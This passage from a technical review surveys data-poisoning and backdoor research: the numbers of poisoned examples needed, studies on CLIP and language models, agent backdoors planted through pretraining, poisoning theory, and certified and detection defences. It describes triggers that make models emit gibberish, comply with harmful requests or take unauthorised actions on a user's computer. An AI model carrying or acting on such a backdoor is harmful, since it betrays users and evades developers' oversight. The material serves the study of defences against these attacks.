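On TinyImageNet, EPA did not predict which pictures were easy to attack. In one test of gradient matching, the pictures with the lowest EPA were the hardest to attack. The success rate was 25% for that group, 84.4% for the middle group and 65.6% for the highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training pictures per class were too few for the model to learn the classes properly, which would make its predictions during training too erratic to be informative.

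## Experiments on how many poisoned examples are needed as datasets grow

An attack may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. But researchers usually state the number as a share of the training set, which Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised. This makes larger datasets seem safer, because the attacker has to supply more examples to reach the same share.

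Suppose 250 poisoned examples are just enough to attack a model trained on a million examples, or 0.025% of the data. The developer then collects a hundred times as much data. The attacker now needs 25,000 poisoned examples if the attack requires a fixed share of the data, but still only 250, or 0.00025%, if it requires a fixed number. In that case, collecting more data might even help the attacker, since a larger dataset usually draws on more sources to tamper with.

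The logistic regression example from the 2017 experiment suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed can either stay fixed or grow with the dataset. The attacker needed 23 poisoned examples to outweigh four clean ones with the trigger, regardless of how many clean examples lacked it. But if the dataset grows a hundredfold and the trigger stays equally common, 400 clean examples contain it, and solving *n*/(*n* + 400) = 0.85 gives about 2,267 poisoned examples. A trigger that never appears in clean data should therefore need a fixed number of poisoned examples, while an everyday object used as a trigger should need something closer to a fixed share of the dataset.

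### Pictures with captions from the web

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes an early test on CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures and has one network for pictures and another for text. Training gives each picture and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a new picture, the user compares its embedding with those of short descriptions, one for each possible label. Nobody checks the training captions by hand, so an attacker can post a picture online with a false caption.

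The main dataset had about three million captioned pictures. In the single-input attack, three poisoned examples gave the target picture the intended label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of attempts. An attack that used a small checkerboard patch as its trigger needed 300 poisoned pictures to succeed about half the time.

The first number is so small because every poisoned example shows the target picture, so the model only has to memorise it. The attacker varies the captions, since the model could otherwise learn to move the caption's embedding instead of the picture's. For the trigger, each poisoned example shows a different picture with the patch, and the model has to learn to respond to the patch regardless of the rest of the picture, even in pictures it has never seen.

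Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset, from 50,000 pictures to three million. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size. With 75, it was as strong up to a million pictures but weaker at two and three million. To save computation, they measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the embeddings of two different pictures became when both had the patch.

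They concluded that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as it contains enough poisoned examples. But the results could also be explained by the attack needing a fixed share of the data. For example, if it needed 0.0075%, the attacker would need 75 poisoned pictures in a dataset of one million and 225 in a dataset of three million, so 300 would have been enough at every size tested.

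### 250 documents in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of four sizes from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so larger models trained on more data.

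The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoored model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

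They measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(1/*m*) × Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The table shows the results with 250 poisoned documents. The last column comes from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study, which it ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

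| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400 to 500 |

The attack worked on all four models, although the poisoned share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, it failed on every model.

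This comparison changes model size and dataset size together. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem by varying the amount of data for the same model size. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents failed at about 0.0028% of the smallest dataset, while 250 succeeded at about 0.00175% of the largest. The smaller share worked because it contained more documents, so success can't depend on poisoning a fixed share of the data.

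The "near-constant number" is approximate. The models needed somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the number could have doubled from one model to another without changing which runs succeeded. The charts of perplexity during training, which are more precise, show that the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and after 100 to 125 in the two largest, so the larger models needed slightly fewer.

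In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tried to teach a model a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because it has to update its weights on poisoned data several times to learn the behaviour.

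### A hundredfold increase in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The main backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For every poisoned example, the training data also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data consisted of harmless requests, and increasing their number by as much as a hundredfold had little effect on the attack.

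The results were clearest for the attack that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. At all three dataset sizes, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the dataset, 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 would have become 5,000 among 100,000.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results. With *m* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the success rate is about

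(2/*n*)^(0.9^*m*).

Setting this to 0.8 and solving for *m* gives 32 examples when *n* is 1,000 and 37 when it is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than those in the actual runs, possibly because the constants in the formula are rounded. But their ratio doesn't depend on the 0.9, so the formula implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

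The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A figure such as 250 documents therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the behaviour.

Later clean training also weakened these backdoors. When the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the language-switching rate to below 30%.

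### Where the share still matters

Availability poisoning seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share *ε* of a language model's training text and measured its perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly

*C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in this formula. Poison without a trigger affects the same predictions that the clean text trains, so more clean text can outweigh it. In their theory, training minimises

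(1 − *ε*) × (loss on clean data) + *ε* × (loss on poisoned data),

which stays the same if both kinds of data grow in proportion.

### More complex behaviour

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays fixed for larger models or more complex behaviours. Producing gibberish is very simple, since the model can ignore the rest of the prompt. Switching to German and answering a harmful request are harder, but both use abilities the model already has. None of these tests required a model to take a particular action in an unfamiliar situation.

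In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent, a language model that can operate software, to add an action its user had not requested. Across 161 runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when those made up almost half the data. The share did affect how selective the backdoor was. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger.

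Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poison in the initial training data can affect an agent after later clean training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action on its user's computer.

The researchers then trained the models on clean data in three stages: example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and practice on computer tasks. They tested each agent on about 1,000 requests, taking 32 samples of its response to each. The headline success rate of 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 samples showed the behaviour. The behaviour appeared in 50.9% of individual samples. The table gives both measures, averaged over three training runs, for a trigger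 made of ordinary text and one made of rare characters.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 | Ordinary text, one sample | Rare characters, any of 32 | Rare characters, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The measures can differ widely. If each independent sample had a 5% chance of success, about 81% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 samples. Hu and colleagues argue that counting any success is appropriate because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. That is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success, but the single-sample rate applies to a user who meets the trigger once.

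The later clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the rate of success in at least one of 32 samples was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. For the rare-character trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The clean training made the backdoor easier to trigger with ordinary text, for which the rate before these stages was only 30.2% because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

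Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a little clean training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained on examples that directly opposed the backdoor behaviour, German questions with English answers, while the later training in the agent study did not target the backdoor. The agent study also used far more poisoned data.

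### Why 250 documents were not enough for the agents

In the agent study, a poison rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 poisoned documents. In additional runs with 250, the attack never succeeded. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests after all the clean training, even when a request counted as a success if any of its 32 samples succeeded.

The documents in the agent study averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 that produced gibberish. Even 2,500 of the shorter documents, which contained slightly more text than those 250 longer ones, had almost no effect. The more complex behaviour, together with the later training, evidently required much more poison.

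The attack's success also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the training data gave a success rate of 92.7% with one style of document and 3.2% with another.

All three models in the main runs had the same amount of data and the same amount of poison, so these runs can't show whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset. Larger models were more vulnerable under those conditions. In the additional runs, 50,000 documents with the rare-character trigger gave the following results after all the clean training.

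| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Success in any of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither rule fits these figures, but each figure comes from a single training run. Even at the full 0.1%, results from three runs of the largest model with the same trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance may explain much of the variation.

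### What this means for face recognition

Backdoors in language models and image classifiers probably work for the same reason. In both, the poisoned examples contain a trigger that few or no clean examples contradict, and a large model can learn a pattern from a few examples. *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023) also found that larger image classifiers are easier to backdoor. In the CLIP experiments, a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

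The 57 images in the 2017 glasses experiment and the 250 documents can't be compared directly. An image classifier gets one label for each picture, whereas a language model learns to predict every token in a document, including hundreds of random ones in the gibberish experiment. Image classifiers also usually train on the same pictures many times. Carlini and Terzis used 30 rounds of training, so their model saw 300 poisoned pictures about 9,000 times in total. Hu and colleagues went through their text only once.

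The measures of success also differ. A rise in perplexity shows that a model's text has become less predictable, whereas a door-entry system makes a yes-or-no decision, so a backdoor that moves a face's embedding only most of the way to a match fails.

Whether an attacker needs more poisoned examples as a dataset grows may depend mostly on how common the trigger is in ordinary data. The language-model experiments that best support a fixed number of poisoned examples used trigger phrases that hardly ever occur in ordinary text. Glasses are common in photographs of faces, so an attacker who uses a popular pair as the trigger would probably need more poisoned photographs as the collection grows, while one who uses a very unusual pair might not.

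Existing face-recognition experiments don't show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset, because they mostly varied the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, which changes both together. For example, *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports a success rate of 95.4% with 30 poisoned images among 4,921 photographs of public figures. Similarly, a backdoor in a face extractor worked at a poison rate of 0.0005 but disappeared at 0.0001, which may be because the share was too low or because the few hundred poisoned images at that rate were too few.

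One proposed explanation for that collapse is that the extractor forgot the backdoor between poisoned batches because there were too few of them. The language-model results weaken this as a general explanation. The model still learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, even though fewer than one batch in ten contained poison unless batches held more than 100 million tokens.

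A direct test would add the same poisoned photographs to, say, one million, ten million and 100 million clean ones and train an extractor on each collection, once with common glasses as the trigger and once with a rare pair. If an attack using the rare pair takes a fixed number of poisoned photographs regardless of the collection's size, a poison rate too low to work in the smallest collection could be more than enough in the largest.

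## What has been proved

Experiments test only known attacks, so a defence that stops gradient matching may fail against a new attack. A theorem can cover every attack within a budget, such as 100 altered training examples, including attacks not yet invented. It can also cover every training method, and so show that no defence will work in a given setting. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, which are often unrealistic for neural networks.

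Most theorems on single-input attacks assume the same setup. A developer collects *m* training examples, and a target input comes from the same source. The attacker sees both and changes up to *b* of the examples. The developer then trains a model on the result without knowing the target. The targeted error is the share of inputs that the attacker could get misclassified this way, making a new set of up to *b* changes to the original examples for each input. A targeted error of 30% therefore means that the attacker could make the model misclassify any one input in that 30%, but not necessarily all of them with the same poisoned training set.

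The main results also assume that at least one of the rules the model could learn labels every input correctly. For a linear classifier, this means that a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly.

### Poison with correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of training examples but has to label them all correctly. The paper shows by example that two accurate training methods can differ completely in how easy they are to attack.

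Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1, and the right answer is always "no". The model is an interval, and it answers "yes" for numbers inside the interval and "no" for the rest. One learning method picks the shortest interval that fits the training data. Here that interval is empty, and it stays empty when an attacker adds correctly labelled examples. A second method picks the longest interval that fits, which is the widest gap between the "no" examples. An attacker who wants a "yes" for 0.42 can add many "no" examples everywhere except in the gap around 0.42, so that this gap becomes the widest and the model answers "yes". This works for any number that isn't in the training data. The targeted error is therefore 0% for the first method and 100% for the second.

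Blum and colleagues proved that no training method for linear classifiers with two or more features is safe against unlimited poison of this kind. In the three-dimensional version of the proof, the inputs lie on a sphere, and the true boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle. All the genuine examples lie on this circle and have the label "yes". The attacker adds "no" examples around a second circle of the same size, which touches the first only at the target. These labels are correct, because the second circle lies on the "no" side. Two rules now fit all the data, one with the first circle as its boundary and one with the second. They give the target different labels, so the developer can only guess which label is correct.

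That proof needs genuine data exactly on the boundary. If there is a gap between the classes, safe methods exist, but the number of examples they need can grow exponentially with the number of features. The support vector machine, a standard method that chooses the boundary with the widest gap, can need that many even when the attacker adds a single correctly labelled example. For some data sources with *n* features, its average targeted error stays above *ε* if the training set has fewer than

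e^(*n*/128) / (768 × *ε*)

examples. With the 3,072 colour values of a small picture and *ε* at 5%, this comes to about 690 million. With 512 features, the length of the face embeddings in the pipeline tests, it comes to fewer than two examples, so the theorem is no obstacle there. The data source in the proof is also an artificial one, chosen to be difficult.

### When learning remains possible

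In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) studied attackers who can replace training examples with any others, including wrongly labelled ones. They proved that learning remains possible if the number of examples the attacker can replace grows more slowly than the dataset, for example as its square root.

The simplest method analysed is to train on a secret random sample of √(*m*/*b*) examples, where *m* is the number of examples available and *b* is the number the attacker can poison. If there are a million examples and the attacker can poison 100 of them, the sample contains 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 100 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 1%. The attacker can't improve on this, because he doesn't know which examples the developer will draw. But the developer throws away 99.99% of the data.

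A second method keeps all the data. It splits them into about √(*b* × *m*) parts, trains a model on each and takes the majority answer. In the same case, that makes 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the attacker can reach at most 100 parts, or 1%. If the budget is the square root of the dataset size, the individual models improve as the dataset grows, because each trains on more examples, and the attacker can reach a smaller share of them. With 10,000 examples, there are 1,000 parts of ten examples, and the attacker can reach at most 10% of the parts. With a hundred million examples, there are a million parts of 100 examples, and the attacker can reach at most 1% of the parts.

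By contrast, the targeted error can approach 100% if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues show this with two circles, one above the other. Points on the upper circle are labelled "yes" and points on the lower one "no", so a level plane between the circles separates the classes. To attack a target on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane now separates the classes. The altered data look exactly like genuine data from another source, one for which the tilted plane is correct, so a method that becomes ever more accurate with more data must get the target wrong. This works for practically every target.

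The same paper includes experiments on real data with four kinds of model. The more accurate models, such as convolutional networks, tended to be easier to attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes them easier to confuse about one input.

### The best achievable error

A developer can avoid the result with the two circles by accepting a small error. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that if the attacker can replace a share *η* of the training set, the best achievable targeted error is proportional to

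*η* × *d*,

where *d* is the VC dimension of the model class. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns methods whose ordinary error falls to zero as the data grow. Such a method has to fit even a tiny arc of unusual labels, whereas the one in the 2022 proof never fits the data that closely.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs, suitably placed, that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can divide a sheet of paper into a "yes" side and a "no" side. Straight lines can produce all eight possible labellings of three points that don't lie on one line, but they can't produce all 16 labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers with *n* features, the VC dimension is *n* + 1.

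If the attacker controls 0.1% of the data and we ignore the constants in the theorem, *η* × *d* for a linear classifier with two features is 0.001 × 3, or 0.3%. With 100 features it is about 10%, and with 1,000 it exceeds 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing. The true figures could be several times larger or smaller, because Hanneke and colleagues left a large gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds.

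The model's flexibility matters because the attacker can concentrate all his changes on one kind of input. Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples includes 100 rare kinds of input with ten examples each, and the attacker can replace ten examples. That is enough to remove every example of the kind his target belongs to. If the model is flexible enough to label each kind independently, the developer can't infer the target's label from the remaining data and has to guess. The rare kinds make up 10% of inputs, and half the guesses are wrong, so the targeted error is about 5%.

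The method that achieves the best rate again splits the data, trains a model on each part and takes a vote. It makes about 7 × *η* × *m* parts, so with a million examples (*m*) and an attacker's share (*η*) of 0.1%, there are 7,000 parts of about 143 examples. The attacker can poison at most 1,000 parts. He needs 3,500 votes to win, so at least 2,500 of the models trained on clean parts would have to be wrong already. With 100 million examples there would be 700,000 parts, still of about 143 examples each. More data therefore doesn't reduce the error if the attacker's share stays the same, but it does if the number of poisoned examples is fixed, because his share then shrinks. Blum and colleagues had found almost the same rule for correctly labelled poison, where the number of training examples needed grows nearly in proportion to the number of poisoned ones.

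Labelling mistakes in the genuine data make the problem harder. Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the target is the next toss, and the attacker can change 100 tosses. Without an attack, a developer who predicts the more common side would be wrong half the time. But the number of heads is usually between 4,900 and 5,100, so an attacker who knows the next toss can nearly always give the wrong side a majority. The developer is then wrong about 98% of the time.

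Making predictions partly random limits the damage. The developer could predict heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of heads rises from 40% to 60%. Changing 100 tosses then moves the share by one percentage point and the probability by five percentage points, so the error rises only to 55%. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues proved that with randomised methods the smallest achievable increase in error is about √(*η* × *d*), apart from logarithmic factors. This settled a question that Hanneke and colleagues had left open. The result holds even if the attacker sees the developer's random numbers in advance. For a linear classifier with two features and *η* at 0.1%, the increase is about 5.5%, again ignoring constants, compared with 0.3% when the genuine labels contain no mistakes.

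### Triggers and spare capacity

All these theorems assume that the target comes from the same source as the training data. An input with a trigger does not, and more clean data don't help in that case, as in the logistic regression example.

Manoj and Blum generalized this with memorization capacity, which measures a model's room to learn rules that ordinary data do not constrain. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all practically absent from ordinary data, to which the model could give either label, in any combination, while still answering correctly on ordinary inputs.

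For two-class problems without labelling mistakes, a trigger attack is provably possible if the spare capacity for the available triggers is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. A spare capacity of *k* lets an attacker plant *k* different backdoors at once.

Suppose pictures have 3,072 colour values but vary in only 500 independent directions. A linear classifier then has a spare capacity of at least 2,572, because its weights in the other 2,572 directions don't affect how it classifies ordinary pictures. If there are enough unused directions, even a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the genuine data.

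Data that fill the whole space of possible inputs can reduce the spare capacity to zero. If every shift of a linear boundary changes the answer for some ordinary inputs, the attacker can't add a backdoor. But for more flexible models, full coverage isn't always enough to prevent one. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer changes once, from "no" to "yes". A model that can change its answer five times has four spare changes. The attacker can use them in pairs to alter the answer in two spots so small that ordinary inputs almost never fall there.

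The theory is less useful for predicting how many poisoned examples an attack needs. The number proved sufficient is roughly the VC dimension divided by the failure rate the attacker will accept. For a linear classifier with 100 features and a 10% failure rate, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. For a deep network, it would be far more than the 57 poisoned examples that were enough for an attack in 2017.

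Manoj and Blum also proved that a developer who knows the family of possible triggers can defend against them, given enough data. The developer trains the model to classify images correctly even with any of these triggers added. Poisoned examples pair a trigger with the wrong label, so the model cannot fit them too, and the high training error reveals them. In a test with handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poisoned examples. In practice, though, nobody can list every pair of glasses, scarf or sticker that an attacker might choose.

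### Certificates from a vote

A developer may care more about one particular prediction than about the average over all inputs. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) showed how to calculate a number of training-set changes up to which that prediction provably stays the same.

Their method assigns each training example to one of *k* parts by a fixed calculation on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values. It trains one model on each part, and the label with the most votes wins. Adding or removing an example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winner has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, no set of up to

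(*v*₁ − *v*₂ − *s*) / 2

additions and removals, rounded down, can change the result. Here *s* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

Suppose 30 of 50 models classify a picture as "plane", 12 as "bird" and 8 as other labels, and a tie goes to "plane". The certificate is (30 − 12)/2, or 9. If an attacker adds nine poisoned examples and each moves one vote from "plane" to "bird", the vote is tied at 21 and "plane" still wins. A tenth could make it 20 to 22. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part, so this certificate covers only four altered examples. With 50 models, even a unanimous vote gives a certificate of at most 25.

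The certificate also covers triggers, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without the poison. But it guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Suppose an attacker has already added 57 photographs of people in his glasses, and they fall at random into 50 parts. About 34 of the parts will contain at least one. If that is enough to plant the backdoor in those 34 models, the wrong name wins the vote and gets a certificate.

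The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median certificate is the number of additions or removals at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training examples | Models | Median certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
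| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |

Using more models raises the highest possible certificate but leaves each model with fewer training examples. On MNIST, adding models still helps because digits are easy to classify. On CIFAR-10 with 250 models, each model is trained on only about 200 pictures and is right 35% of the time on its own, so the votes are more divided and the winning class leads by less.

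Training requires a moderate amount of extra computation, since each example goes to only one model. Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and training 1,000 took about five hours. But every prediction requires running all the models. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem, because ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 commonly exceed 90%.

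To be useful for the 2017 face data, a certificate would have to cover 57 added photographs, which would require at least 114 models, all in agreement. Each model would then learn each person's face from about four photographs on average.

### Stronger certificates

Levine and Feizi got much better results against an attacker who can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures, without their labels, and the method divides only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89.02% accuracy with a median guarantee against 392 changed labels. But this guarantee doesn't cover added photographs with a trigger, or the subtly altered pictures that most single-input attacks use.

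Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) strengthened the general certificate in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by using each example in several models. A poisoned example then reaches more models, but some of those were already wrong, so the attacker gains nothing from them. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), they conjectured that if a correct answer takes at least *n* clean examples, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, whatever the defence. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 needed, that would be about 50. If they are right, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

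The constant can still be improved, because the basic certificate assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many label changes each model can withstand. In the vote between "plane" and "bird", the attacker has to change ten models' votes. If each vote takes three label changes to change, the attacker needs 30, and the certificate rises from 9 to 29.

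The 2026 method calculates these numbers exactly, in a practical amount of time, for neural networks with sufficiently wide layers. For these networks, splitting the data into a few large parts sometimes gave better guarantees than splitting it into many small ones, and splitting didn't always reveal a network's full robustness. The method covers only label changes, and there is still no equally effective calculation for networks of ordinary width.

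### Counting label changes for linear classifiers

Gupta and colleagues proved that it is hard to compute exactly how many training labels must change to flip the prediction on one chosen input, even for a linear classifier. The number they studied is the fewest changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives that input the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

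Their proof starts from the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end, which is known to be hard. They turn each point and each link into a training example, and show that the smallest number of labels the attacker must change equals the smallest number of points that must be chosen. In a triangle, it takes two points to cover all three links, so the attacker must change two labels.

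Since the exact number is infeasible to compute for large datasets, they calculated a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the data into small pieces, solved each piece exactly and added up the results. For the upper bound, they added more copies of the target than there were training examples, all with the wrong label, and trained a classifier. The upper bound is the number of original examples that this classifier misclassified, because changing their labels to match its predictions would make it fit the original data perfectly. Both calculations took minutes per target. The table shows averages for six of their 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a newly trained classifier gave the target the wrong label after they changed the labels counted in the upper bound.

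| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,389.91 | 98% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 | 93% |
| Tweets, word counts | 18,000 | 7.70 | 4,256.26 | 100% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |

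The gaps are wide. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound is below one label, so it guarantees almost nothing. The bound can still be informative for individual inputs. In the census data, it is zero for most people but above 500 labels for 5% of them.

The low success rate for digits also limits what we can conclude from the example of the 0. Changing two labels makes a classifier that labels it as a 4 possible, but the developer's training may produce a different classifier.

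Even a high lower bound isn't a full guarantee, because it assumes a classifier that fits every altered label. Training in practice allows some errors, so an attacker may need fewer changes. On the text dataset Emo, the average lower bound is 560 label changes. An earlier method, which uses knowledge of the developer's classifier, found attacks on 77% of the targets with an average of 232 changes. The two averages cover different sets of targets, but the gap suggests that the bound's assumption excludes some attacks that need fewer changes.

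### Large networks and unknown budgets

The formula for the best achievable error is of little practical use for modern networks. A network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension *d* in the millions. If *d* is one million and the attacker controls 0.01% of the data, *η* × *d* is 100, but no error rate can exceed 1. This doesn't prove that such a network is easy to attack, because the matching lower bound applies to a specially constructed data source and never guarantees the attacker more than a 1% error. Real photographs may be much easier to learn safely than data from that source.

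Developers also don't know how many examples an attacker can poison. The method that achieves the best rate requires an estimate in advance to set the number of parts. If a developer with a million examples plans for 0.1% poison and makes 7,000 parts, an attacker who poisons 1% has 10,000 poisoned examples, enough to reach every part. Levine and Feizi's certificates don't require an estimate during training, but a certificate of 9 is reassuring only if there is reason to believe the attacker made at most nine changes. The gradient-matching tests on the same dataset altered 500 pictures.

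Each certificate holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples, but one dishonest contributor may supply hundreds. A developer could put all of a contributor's examples in the same part of the training data, so that the limit applied to contributors instead. The certificate would then hold only if the attacker couldn't open many accounts.

Many developers also start from a network that someone else has trained. If all 50 models share a feature extractor and the attacker poisoned its training data, one poisoned example can affect every vote, and the certificate no longer holds.

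## Tests of detection and removal

Guaranteed defences cover only small numbers of poisoned examples, so developers also use defences without proofs, which they evaluate by testing. A defence can clean the data before training, change the training itself, examine the finished model, or check each input while the model is in use. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, urge researchers to test defences against attackers who know about them. Many published tests use only attacks designed without the defence in mind.

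### Odd examples under one label

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two well-known methods for cleaning data, look for poisoned examples among those with the same label. To use either, the developer first has to train a network on the suspect data, including any examples that plant a backdoor.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) explains why this can help. A trigger is a strong sign of the target label, so training amplifies it, and the embeddings of poisoned examples move away from those of genuine ones. The developer averages the embeddings under one label and finds the direction in which they vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average in that direction. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models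 of program code.

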